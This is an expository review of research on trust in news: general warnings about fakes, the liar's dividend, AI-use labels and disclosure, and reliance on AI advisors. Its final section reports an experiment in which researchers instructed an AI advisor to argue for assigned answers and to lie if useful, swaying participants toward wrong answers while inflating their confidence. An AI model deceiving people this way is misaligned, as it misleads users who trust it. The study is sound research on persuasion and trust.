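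*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) varied the share of false headlines people saw, without warning them about fakes. Across two online experiments, 2,735 Americans rated headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards.

It is less clear how this affected their judgement of individual headlines. The title of an earlier version of the paper (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023) included "skepticism in news judgment", which became "overconfidence" in the published version. Overconfidence would be a different problem from suspicion, because people who overrate their ability to spot fakes have less reason to check.

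Some non-experimental evidence links bad information with distrust. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity, and found that exposure to misinformation was associated with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both American parties. The study didn't control who saw what, though, and people who already distrust mainstream outlets may go looking for alternatives.

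### Do worried people turn to journalists?

General suspicion would matter less if it sent people to better sources. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) predicted that it would. They started from truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they hear unless something, such as a warning from a third party, makes them suspicious. They expected an alarming article about generative AI to act as such a warning. Readers would become unsure what is real, find the uncertainty unpleasant, and look for verified information. Because journalists verify information, trust in journalism should rise, especially among people who know how journalists work.

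The researchers tested this on 658 Dutch adults in June 2023. Five groups each read a different article about generative AI, written in the style of Nu.nl, a popular and widely trusted Dutch news site. One article was alarmist, one stressed what society could lose, one stressed what it could gain, one played down the threat and one was neutral. A sixth group read about older workers in the labour market. All participants then saw four captioned pictures, two real and two made by AI. They said whether each was real and how certain they were, then answered questions about journalism.

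Trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower after the alarmist article and 0.35 points lower after the article about losses than in the comparison group, on a seven-point scale where the average was 4.85. These differences are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, several times the fall in the SZ experiment. The other three articles had no clear effect on trust.

The study found almost no other effects. None of the articles made people less certain about the pictures, or changed how much they intended to follow or pay for journalism, how important they thought verification and independence were, or how sceptical or cynical they were about the media. Knowledge of journalism made no difference either, though few participants knew much about it. On average, they correctly answered about two of six true-or-false questions, one of which was whether the prime minister decides what the public broadcaster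 reports.

The alarming articles didn't make people uncertain, so the experiment didn't really test what uncertain people do. Trust fell for some other reason. Dobber and colleagues suggest that people may not draw a firm line between journalism and other information, so a warning about one affects the other.

The two significant results may be due to chance, since the study made 30 comparisons (five articles by six outcomes) and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. But both concerned the same outcome and came from the two articles meant to alarm people, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The null results are also weak evidence, because with about 110 people per group, the study would usually miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The extra reading that SZ recorded was far smaller than that, so the Dutch experiment doesn't contradict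 the German one.

Other work suggests that it matters whom the coverage blames. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. It also reports that most such coverage explicitly blames social media, which tells readers what to distrust and, by implication, what to trust instead. An article warning that AI can fake anything doesn't make that distinction. The SZ quiz did, in a way, because it came from the newspaper itself. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has directly compared warnings that make the distinction with warnings that don't.

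### When a politician calls a true story fake

General suspicion helps a politician caught on a real recording to dismiss it as fake, because people know that anyone can fake one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who dismissed recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that the recordings were authentic.

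The three researchers measured the dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal, in which a former politician had said something offensive, by reading a text or watching the video. In most of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

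False denials of written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD in the first version and 0.21 SD in the second. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read such a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less negative toward the politician.

Falsely dismissing a real video as fake mostly failed. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, for claims that blamed opponents, in November 2022. By then 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. A Brookings article by the same team, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, suggests that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows. The experiments ended before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video may well offer less protection against these claims now than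 it did in 2022.

It is unclear how much of this depends on AI. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that a story was misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The misinformation claim earned more support than the apology, but its small lead over the plain denial could be due to chance. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so part of the dividend may simply be what they have always gained by lying. Schiff and colleagues also didn't vary how much participants knew about fakes. Testing whether warnings make the lie more effective would require showing people a video like the Canadian one before they see the scandal.

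The lie also did not detectably reduce trust in the media, compared with the politician staying silent. Three experiments found no clear change in belief in the scandal, but in a fourth, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. People can apparently doubt one true report without losing trust in the media as a whole, and a survey of general trust would miss that doubt. In one of the experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim erased the gain in support, which had been small to begin with.

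### How much suspicion is warranted?

Defenders of warnings could accept all these findings and still argue that people should be more suspicious when fakes are common. Tulin and colleagues partly agree, noting that the amount of false information varies by platform and topic, and that more scepticism may be desirable in a crisis, when rumours spread faster than people can check them.

Whether warnings improve people's judgement or make them generally suspicious depends on how common fakes are, and the experiments did not use realistic proportions. Half of the items in the Canadian test were false, as were half of the Dutch pictures and two of the five statements that Hoes and colleagues used. In the work by Altay and colleagues, even the set with the fewest false headlines was 17% false. Dobber and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 6% of people's ordinary news diets in the United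 States and Europe is false. In contrast, every scandal in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues was real, so any doubt about whether the politician had said the words was a mistake, and the design could not show a benefit from doubt.

Suppose a warning lowers belief in false items by an amount *a* and belief in true items by an amount *b*, and that believing a false item is as bad as disbelieving a true one. The warning then helps only if the share of false items is higher than *b*/(*a* + *b*). In the Canadian experiment the two amounts were about equal, so the video would help only where more than half of the news is false. Where 5% is false, it would stop people from believing about 19 true items for every false one.

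The same calculation is possible for three of the posts in the American results from Hoes and colleagues. The falls are in points on a four-point accuracy scale.

| Post | Fall in belief in false statements | Fall in belief in true statements | Helps if more than this share is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that names the source of the claim | 0.352 | 0.106 | 23% |
| News coverage saying misinformation is not widespread | 0.271 | 0.132 | 33% |
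| News coverage without that context | 0.142 | 0.125 | 47% |

These thresholds are rough. The margin of error on the second number in the top row is enough by itself to put that row's threshold anywhere from 3% to 36%. But they show that the quality of a warning matters as much as the number of fakes. In a feed where a third of the claims are false, a fact-check might do more good than harm, while general alarm would do net harm. For an average news diet, all three probably do more harm than good.

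A single feed can contain far more fakes than people see on average, though, and someone whose feed really is half fake would be right to become as wary as the Canadian participants, and probably warier.

Work from 2025 also suggests that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Tulin and colleagues cite this finding from a meta-analysis, a study that pools many earlier ones. If so, there is more to gain from helping people believe accurate reports than from making them even warier. Some researchers have begun testing tips that explain how to recognise reliable news, and Tulin and colleagues recommend that warnings at least direct people to good sources.

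It is uncertain how long the suspicion lasts, though the effects of a single warning seem to wear off. Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after a week and found that all the effects had gone, and the SZ team could not detect any effect of its quiz a year later. But people outside experiments hear such warnings repeatedly, and none of these studies measured the effect of hearing them for months.

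Participants also had to give their verdicts on the spot. A suspicious reader at home can spend a few minutes checking a true story instead of rejecting it. Tulin and colleagues think that scepticism which leads people to check could make up for some of the harm, but it isn't obvious that many people would check. In the Loughborough experiment, 35 of the 2,005 participants said they had looked for more information after watching the Obama video.

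## Labels that say AI was used, and what they cost the publisher

Unlike a general warning about fakes, an AI label applies to a specific article, headline or picture. China and the European Union have adopted rules that require labels on some AI-generated content, and platforms such as Meta and TikTok have introduced their own. Supporters hope labels will let readers know when AI was used. The worry is that honest publishers will lose trust for disclosing AI use that their rivals hide.

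An AI label might make readers doubt the labelled item, its publisher, or other things they read. Researchers have learned a good deal about how labels affect belief in the item, less about how they affect trust in the publisher, and rather little about how they affect trust in other material.

### Belief in the labelled item

The experiment with the best sample is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which surveyed 3,861 British people aged 16 and over in mid-2024. They came from a panel that recruits its members through randomly chosen postal addresses, whereas most earlier studies used volunteers from online panels, who may not react as the wider public does.

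All participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to all citizens whether or not they work. For half of them, the researchers added the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon to the end of the article. Independently of this label, they also varied whether the article covered only the benefits of the policy or also the costs, and whether participants first read a short explanation of generative AI.

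The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it a full point lower. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy didn't detectably change, though a single article may not have changed many opinions even without the label.

The explanation of generative AI removed most of the label's penalty, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to make the label more damaging. Their estimates imply a fall of roughly 0.24 points among people who went straight to the article and 0.08 among those who read the explanation first, but the difference between these figures is uncertain. At the time, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, as the researchers suggest, the penalty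 may well be smaller now.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a pair of experiments, run in 2023, on how people interpret such a label. Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered people's ratings of accuracy and their willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. A label saying that a headline was false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so readers didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human-written originals, so they didn't dislike its writing either.

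In the second experiment, with about 3,000 people, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. The label had no clear effect on people told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings among people told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among people given no explanation. Readers who see a label without an explanation apparently assume that AI did everything without human supervision.

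Some studies find no penalty for labeling. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Americans read short AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports that the arguments moved the 1,601 participants' support by almost ten percentage points on average. Persuasion and judged accuracy did not differ significantly whether the label credited an AI model, a human expert or nobody, although 92% of participants said they believed the label. But the AI label described the model as an expert trained in American policy, which is more flattering than a newspaper's label is likely to be.

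*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism. Only ten tested disclosures of AI use, and most of those found either no effect or one that depended on circumstances. But a study of a few hundred people will usually miss a change of two or three percentage points, so these results don't rule out a small effect. A label probably lowers belief in an item slightly, and by less when readers know that a person was in charge. The review likewise found that scepticism was more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight.

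### Trust in the publisher

A slightly lower rating for one article would matter less to a newspaper if readers still trusted the paper. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a working paper in a University of Warwick series, used pictures to test whether they do. In the experiment, 2,870 British adults read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. The article carried either the original news agency photograph or a close imitation that the researchers had made with the image generator DALL·E. Some readers also saw a line under the picture giving its source.

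Readers knew they could request the site's weekly newsletter afterwards, and the researchers used these requests to measure demand. They then asked readers whether the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture | Line underneath | Readers who thought AI made it | Readers who asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
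| AI image | None | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image | AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Many readers seem to have ignored the labels. Nearly half of those who saw the AI label said the picture was not AI-made, while more than four in ten of those who saw the photographer's credit said it was AI-made. Newsletter requests hardly differed between the groups, but the study could have missed a difference of five percentage points, and a publisher would care about a real drop from 39% to 37%. The groups also gave the outlet similar ratings for accuracy, trustworthiness and quality, except that people who saw the labelled AI image rated it lower than people who saw the credited photograph.

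Adena and colleagues put more weight on what readers believed. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter than people who thought it was real, and they thought worse of the outlet, whichever picture they had seen. The researchers conclude that belief drives behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because they did not assign the beliefs at random and asked about them after the newsletter decision. Someone who disliked the article, or who already distrusted online news, may be more likely to guess that a picture is fake.

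The researchers tried to address this by using only the extra suspicion that the randomly assigned labels caused. In that analysis, thinking a picture was AI-made lowered ratings of the outlet, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful.

The paper also reports that AI images raise demand by about ten points among readers who misjudge the picture's origin. But those who misjudged the AI image thought it was real, and those who misjudged the photograph thought it was AI-made, so the comparison again measures the effect of suspicion. Among readers who held the same belief about a picture's origin, the true origin made no systematic difference.

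Outside journalism, the loss of trust looks larger. *The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona asked people how much they trusted professors, analysts, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers dropped 20% when the designers disclosed using AI. Disclosure also reduced trust among people who liked technology, but by somewhat less.

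Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a drop in perceived legitimacy, which is the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper and accepted way. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and using AI can look like a shortcut. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that disclosure made the work seem less typical of the job, less committed and less authentic.

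Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans news articles that an AI company had generated. People trusted the articles less when a label disclosed this, but they did not judge them less accurate or less fair. Whether such a loss of trust is a mistake depends on what people wanted from the source. A client who pays a designer for original work has good reason to care who did it, while someone checking tomorrow's weather mostly needs the forecast to be right.

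### Does a longer disclosure help?

If readers assume the worst about a bare label, a publisher might try explaining more. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this on 40 people from around a research campus. They excluded six who said they hadn't noticed or read a disclosure, despite instructions to read it. The other 34 read articles from an invented news outlet, first without any disclosure and then with either a one-line disclosure or a paragraph-long one. The longer version described what AI had done and the human editors' review of the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

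A one-line disclosure of AI use left trust about the same. A paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust only for lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale that goes up to 15. Half of the participants said they would subscribe to the outlet when it disclosed nothing, compared with 44% after the one-line disclosure and 28% after the paragraph. Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source, and they did so for 31% of articles without a disclosure, about 42% with one line and 46% with a paragraph.

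More checking would be a good response to a label, but the study is too small to establish that labels lead to it. Only some of the differences in checking were statistically clear, and everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so the order may explain part of the change. When asked why they had checked, more people mentioned interest in the topic than trust.

The longer text also described more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional AI use rather than to the amount of detail.

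Other studies disagree about whether a label's wording can prevent the loss of trust. Altay and Gilardi prevented it by explaining that AI had played a limited part. Schilke and Reimann tried similar reassurances, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, but trust still fell. One possible reason is that Altay and Gilardi asked about headlines, whereas Schilke and Reimann asked about the people and organisations using AI. A reader can accept that a text is accurate and still think less of its author for using AI.

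### Trust in everything else

Wang and colleagues also tested for spillover by asking people how concerned they were about misinformation in online news. The label did not raise this concern, and the estimate is precise enough that a rise of more than about 0.07 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. This is reassuring because general warnings about fakes can make people doubt true news. But each participant saw one label once, and being concerned about misinformation isn't quite the same as distrusting other outlets.

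Labels could also make people trust unlabelled content too much. When a platform marks some false stories as false, people find the unmarked false stories more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this happens even after people hear an explanation of the labelling policy. AI labels might have the same effect, since platforms will miss some AI-generated content.

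The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mix of human and AI profiles. A label may therefore matter mainly because nearby items lack one. In that case, its effect could fade if most articles were labelled.

### Why origin is a poor guide to accuracy

Labelled items may well be wrong less often than unlabelled ones, as an invented example shows.

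Readers who trust articles less when they are labelled as AI-written can end up favouring the less accurate ones. Suppose people write 1,000 articles, of which 5% are false, and AI writes another 1,000. Careful publishers check 800 of the AI articles, get the false share down to 5% and label them. Less scrupulous sites publish the other 200 unchecked and unlabelled, and half of those are false. Then 5% of the labelled articles are false (40 of 800), compared with 12.5% of the unlabelled ones (150 of 1,200).

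The example depends on careless publishers labelling less often than careful ones, which seems likely wherever labelling relies on a publisher's honesty. Platforms could use detection software instead, but it would miss some AI text and wrongly label some human writing. Altay and Gilardi showed that an AI label makes readers doubt human writing too.

Even if labelled articles were less accurate on average, an AI label would also lower belief in the accurate ones. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, it lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts so, like the Canadian video about disinformation, it would help only where more than half of the items are false. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, which has a larger effect and applies only to false items.

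A Chinese experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* produced a more troubling result. The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes how Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang recruited 433 people online in the spring of 2024 and had them rate the credibility of posts styled like those on Weibo, a platform similar to X. Each person saw eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four with correct information and four from rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top saying it had been detected as AI-generated.

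The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without the label, people rated correct posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones. The label eliminated this gap and left false posts rated very slightly higher, though that difference could be chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that many people in China regard AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more convincing, while AI's reputation for coldness makes correct explanations less convincing. They didn't test this directly. The label lowered ratings of correct posts more among people with more negative views of AI, but it still raised their ratings of some false posts. A simpler possibility is that readers relied on the label instead of the text, and so gave all labelled posts similar ratings.

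The result also rests on only four false posts. The researchers had used a trial run to pick false posts that readers found unconvincing and correct posts that they found credible, so the false posts' credibility ratings had more room to rise. By contrast, Altay and Gilardi's American participants doubted false headlines more when they were labelled. It is too early to conclude that labels generally make false claims more believable, but neither experiment gives evidence that an AI label makes readers better at telling true from false.

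### The case for labelling anyway

Readers say they want labels. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's participants favoured labelling AI-generated news, even though 62% expected a label to lower their own belief in a headline. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, although it was the one that had lowered trust. These preferences can be consistent, because people may want to know how a publisher works and still think less of it when they find out.

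Publishers have a more self-interested reason, which is that somebody may expose them. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Participants read four genuine posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited the post. Others saw no mention of AI, or a statement that the CDC had not used it. A final group read the posts without a label and then learned that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it. (As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had not used AI for any of them.)

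People who found out afterwards that AI was used rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who knew from the start. That is about a third of a standard deviation, much larger than most effects of labels.

Telling people at the start that AI was used lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points, and people learned slightly less from them. The odds of answering a question correctly fell by 17%, which comes to roughly a quarter of a question when scores average 6.3 out of 8. Long and colleagues describe this as retaining 17% less information, which overstates the drop. Describing the posts as "edited" instead of "generated" by AI didn't help.

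Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when a third party exposes AI use than when the user discloses it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". The result is fairly credible because two teams reached it on such different subjects. But the CDC group learned about the AI use and the decision to hide it at the same time, so the concealment may have caused most of the loss of trust. This would fit O'Neill's view that deception harms trust more than error does. These findings concern what people say about trust, so they don't show whether a publisher would lose readers after a real scandal.

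Whether a publisher loses more trust by disclosing its AI use or by hiding it depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a publisher would lose three times as much trust if exposed as it would by disclosing, and that either loss would happen only once. Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If each undisclosed article carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, the total risk passes one in three after about 400 articles. Somebody who uses AI for an occasional blog post might never publish that many, but a busy newsroom could do so within weeks.

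A publisher that discloses AI use can also list the article's sources, which gives readers something to check that the label alone does not. Toff and Simon found that listing the sources used for an AI-generated article largely removed the loss of trust. This looks more promising than softening the label's wording, although it is a single result from 2023.

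## Repeated advice from an assistant that is often wrong

People who use an AI assistant every week could learn how far to trust it from their own experience, as well as from warnings and labels. Psychologists studied this kind of learning for decades before conversational AI existed, using detection aids and statistical formulas. They found that people sometimes stop relying on a good machine after seeing it make a few mistakes, and sometimes don't notice that a machine has gone wrong.

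### What research on automation had found

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call this misuse, in which people rely on automation when they shouldn't. They call the opposite disuse, in which people reject a system that could have helped them. People avoid both by relying on a system as much as its abilities justify, which Lee and See call appropriate reliance. They add that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as an AI assistant is for nearly all its users.

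Inattention explains some misuse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely enough to catch its errors. People detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. According to a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Much like a busy pilot, an office worker who asks an assistant for a figure while finishing a report has to divide their attention. Rare errors probably make complacency worse, because someone who has checked a hundred answers without finding a mistake has little reason to check the next one.

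Errors that people do notice can have the opposite effect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), American students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of army terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

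In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well past business students had done. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then bet on either the model or themselves for ten more forecasts, and earned a dollar for each one that came close.

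The model outperformed people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the studies, 741 people saw the results of both the model and a human forecaster, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but they too tended to avoid it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly fell after they saw their own, larger errors. Their excessive distrust of the model cost them money, since betting on it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

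Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice attributed to an algorithm than to the same advice attributed to other people. This contradicts a common interpretation of the earlier result, that people generally dislike advice from machines. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then told them all that another estimate was 163 pounds (the true figure was 164) and let them revise their guess. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

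The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model if they hadn't seen its results. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of machine advice and lower it when they see errors. But Dietvorst's studies made errors obvious by showing the true answer next to each forecast. An AI assistant can also explain and defend its answers at length, which the statistical model couldn't do.

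### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In each, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The questions were so hard that 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

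Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions in an online chat with "an advisor" and answered those questions again. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct, and the consent form said the study involved some deception. In most groups the advisor was an AI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if useful.

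The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. They covered two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. Depending on the group, the advisor argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer.

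A "helpful" advisor was therefore one that had been right four times, but it could still be wrong the fifth time. The table shows the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and type of advice | Told the right answers? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
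| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students from one American university learned the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was the one they felt least sure about, chosen from either those they had answered correctly or those they had answered incorrectly. They adopted the answer of a previously helpful advisor much more often than that of an unhelpful one, so they had learned something from the advisor's record.

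Participants had not learned enough, because 61% still followed an advisor that had been wrong all four times. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, and the best response is to choose the answer it argues against. Participants knew the advisor was poor. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although most had followed it a few minutes earlier.

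Across the three groups, the final conversation raised participants' average confidence from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer went from 51% to 47%. An assistant can make people much more confident without making them better informed, and confident people have less reason to look for a second opinion.

### What happened without feedback

In the second experiment, 128 students from the same university went through the same procedure, except that nobody told them the correct answers. About nine in ten adopted the advisor's answer, regardless of whether it had been right in all, half or none of the earlier conversations.

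Jones and colleagues had run these two experiments at different times, so the contrast could have come from differences between the students. They ruled this out in the third experiment by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder by changing the fifth question to the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the advisor always argue for the wrong answer.

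With feedback, 67% of people followed an AI advisor that had been helpful and 21% followed one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which shows that the advisor lost little or none of its influence after four wrong answers in a row. The ten-point gap does not show that people prefer bad advisors, because it could easily be due to chance when each group has only about 50 people.

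The 67% all gave up a correct answer for a false one, but they were behaving reasonably. Suppose a participant starts out thinking that every level of advisor accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After the advisor gets four answers out of four right, its expected accuracy is five in six. The participant's own confident answers have been right only two times out of four. If the two now disagree, the odds are five to one in the advisor's favor. If the advisor had instead got all four answers wrong, those odds would be reversed. Both groups with feedback acted fairly closely in line with this calculation. A source that has earned people's trust can mislead them badly when it is wrong, and that risk comes with trusting any imperfect source.

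### Hints and human advisors

Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and were only told, in one line, that the AI assistant had given a certain answer as correct. Across all groups, 17% adopted the final answer after this hint, compared with 42% after a conversation, so the assistant's arguments made people more likely to adopt it.

The advisor's record also affected whether people followed hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had been right and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. The researchers could not detect a difference between the relative size of this effect and that of the effect in conversations. People may therefore have simply learned that the advisor's answers were usually right or usually wrong, without forming anything like a relationship with it. On the researchers' secondary measure, the change in confidence,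 a good record helped conversations somewhat more than hints, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. The participants were 386 American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Of these, 263 made the decisions and got feedback, and the rest played the advisor, with the same instructions as the AI to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% for AI advisors and 50% for human ones.

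The human advisors were other participants who knew no more about billiard balls than the people they advised. They had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. The AI did better than these untrained advisors at explaining physics, but that doesn't show that people would prefer it to a physicist.

Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly afterwards. Most of them had still followed its advice. People who had talked to a human guessed "human" and "AI" about equally often, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they had followed the advice. The groups are small, but this suggests that people responded more to the arguments than to who they thought was making them.

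A better record made people more likely to follow the AI, but had no clear effect for human advisors. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people followed an AI that had been right four times, and 55% followed one that had been right twice. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people reacted more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's. Perhaps people expect machines to be consistent, and so treat a machine's record as a better guide to how it will perform. Another explanation, from Jones and colleagues, is that human advisors often defended correct answers with poor reasoning. One argued that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A participant who hears that, and then learns that the answer was right, may reasonably think the advisor was lucky.

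### Why people needed feedback

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the fourth experiment, 83% of people followed the AI when it disagreed with them in their first conversation, before it had a track record. Among people whose AI advisor was always right, the share rose only to 90% by the fifth conversation, which was not a statistically clear increase.

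The data also allow for some gain in trust, because the AI argued for true answers more often in the first conversations than in the last, and true answers were easier to defend. When the researchers compared conversations with an equal mix of true and false answers, the rate at which participants followed the AI rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and a different version of it gave a weaker result. A good record may therefore add some trust, but participants gave the AI most of their trust before it had a record.

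From that starting point, people need to discover errors before they can correct their trust, and participants without feedback had little chance to discover them. People normally judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already know, but the study's design removed that clue. In the first four conversations, participants were confidently right about two questions and confidently wrong about two, so an advisor that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice.

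People who know a subject well can more easily tell whether an assistant is reliable. If someone's confident answers are right 90% of the time, an assistant that is always right will agree with 90% of them, and one that is always wrong will agree with only 10%. A handful of questions would be enough to tell the two apart without any feedback. An accountant can test an assistant this way on tax rules, but probably not on medicine. Jones's result applies best to subjects where users have nothing reliable to compare the answers with, and people often use assistants for those subjects.

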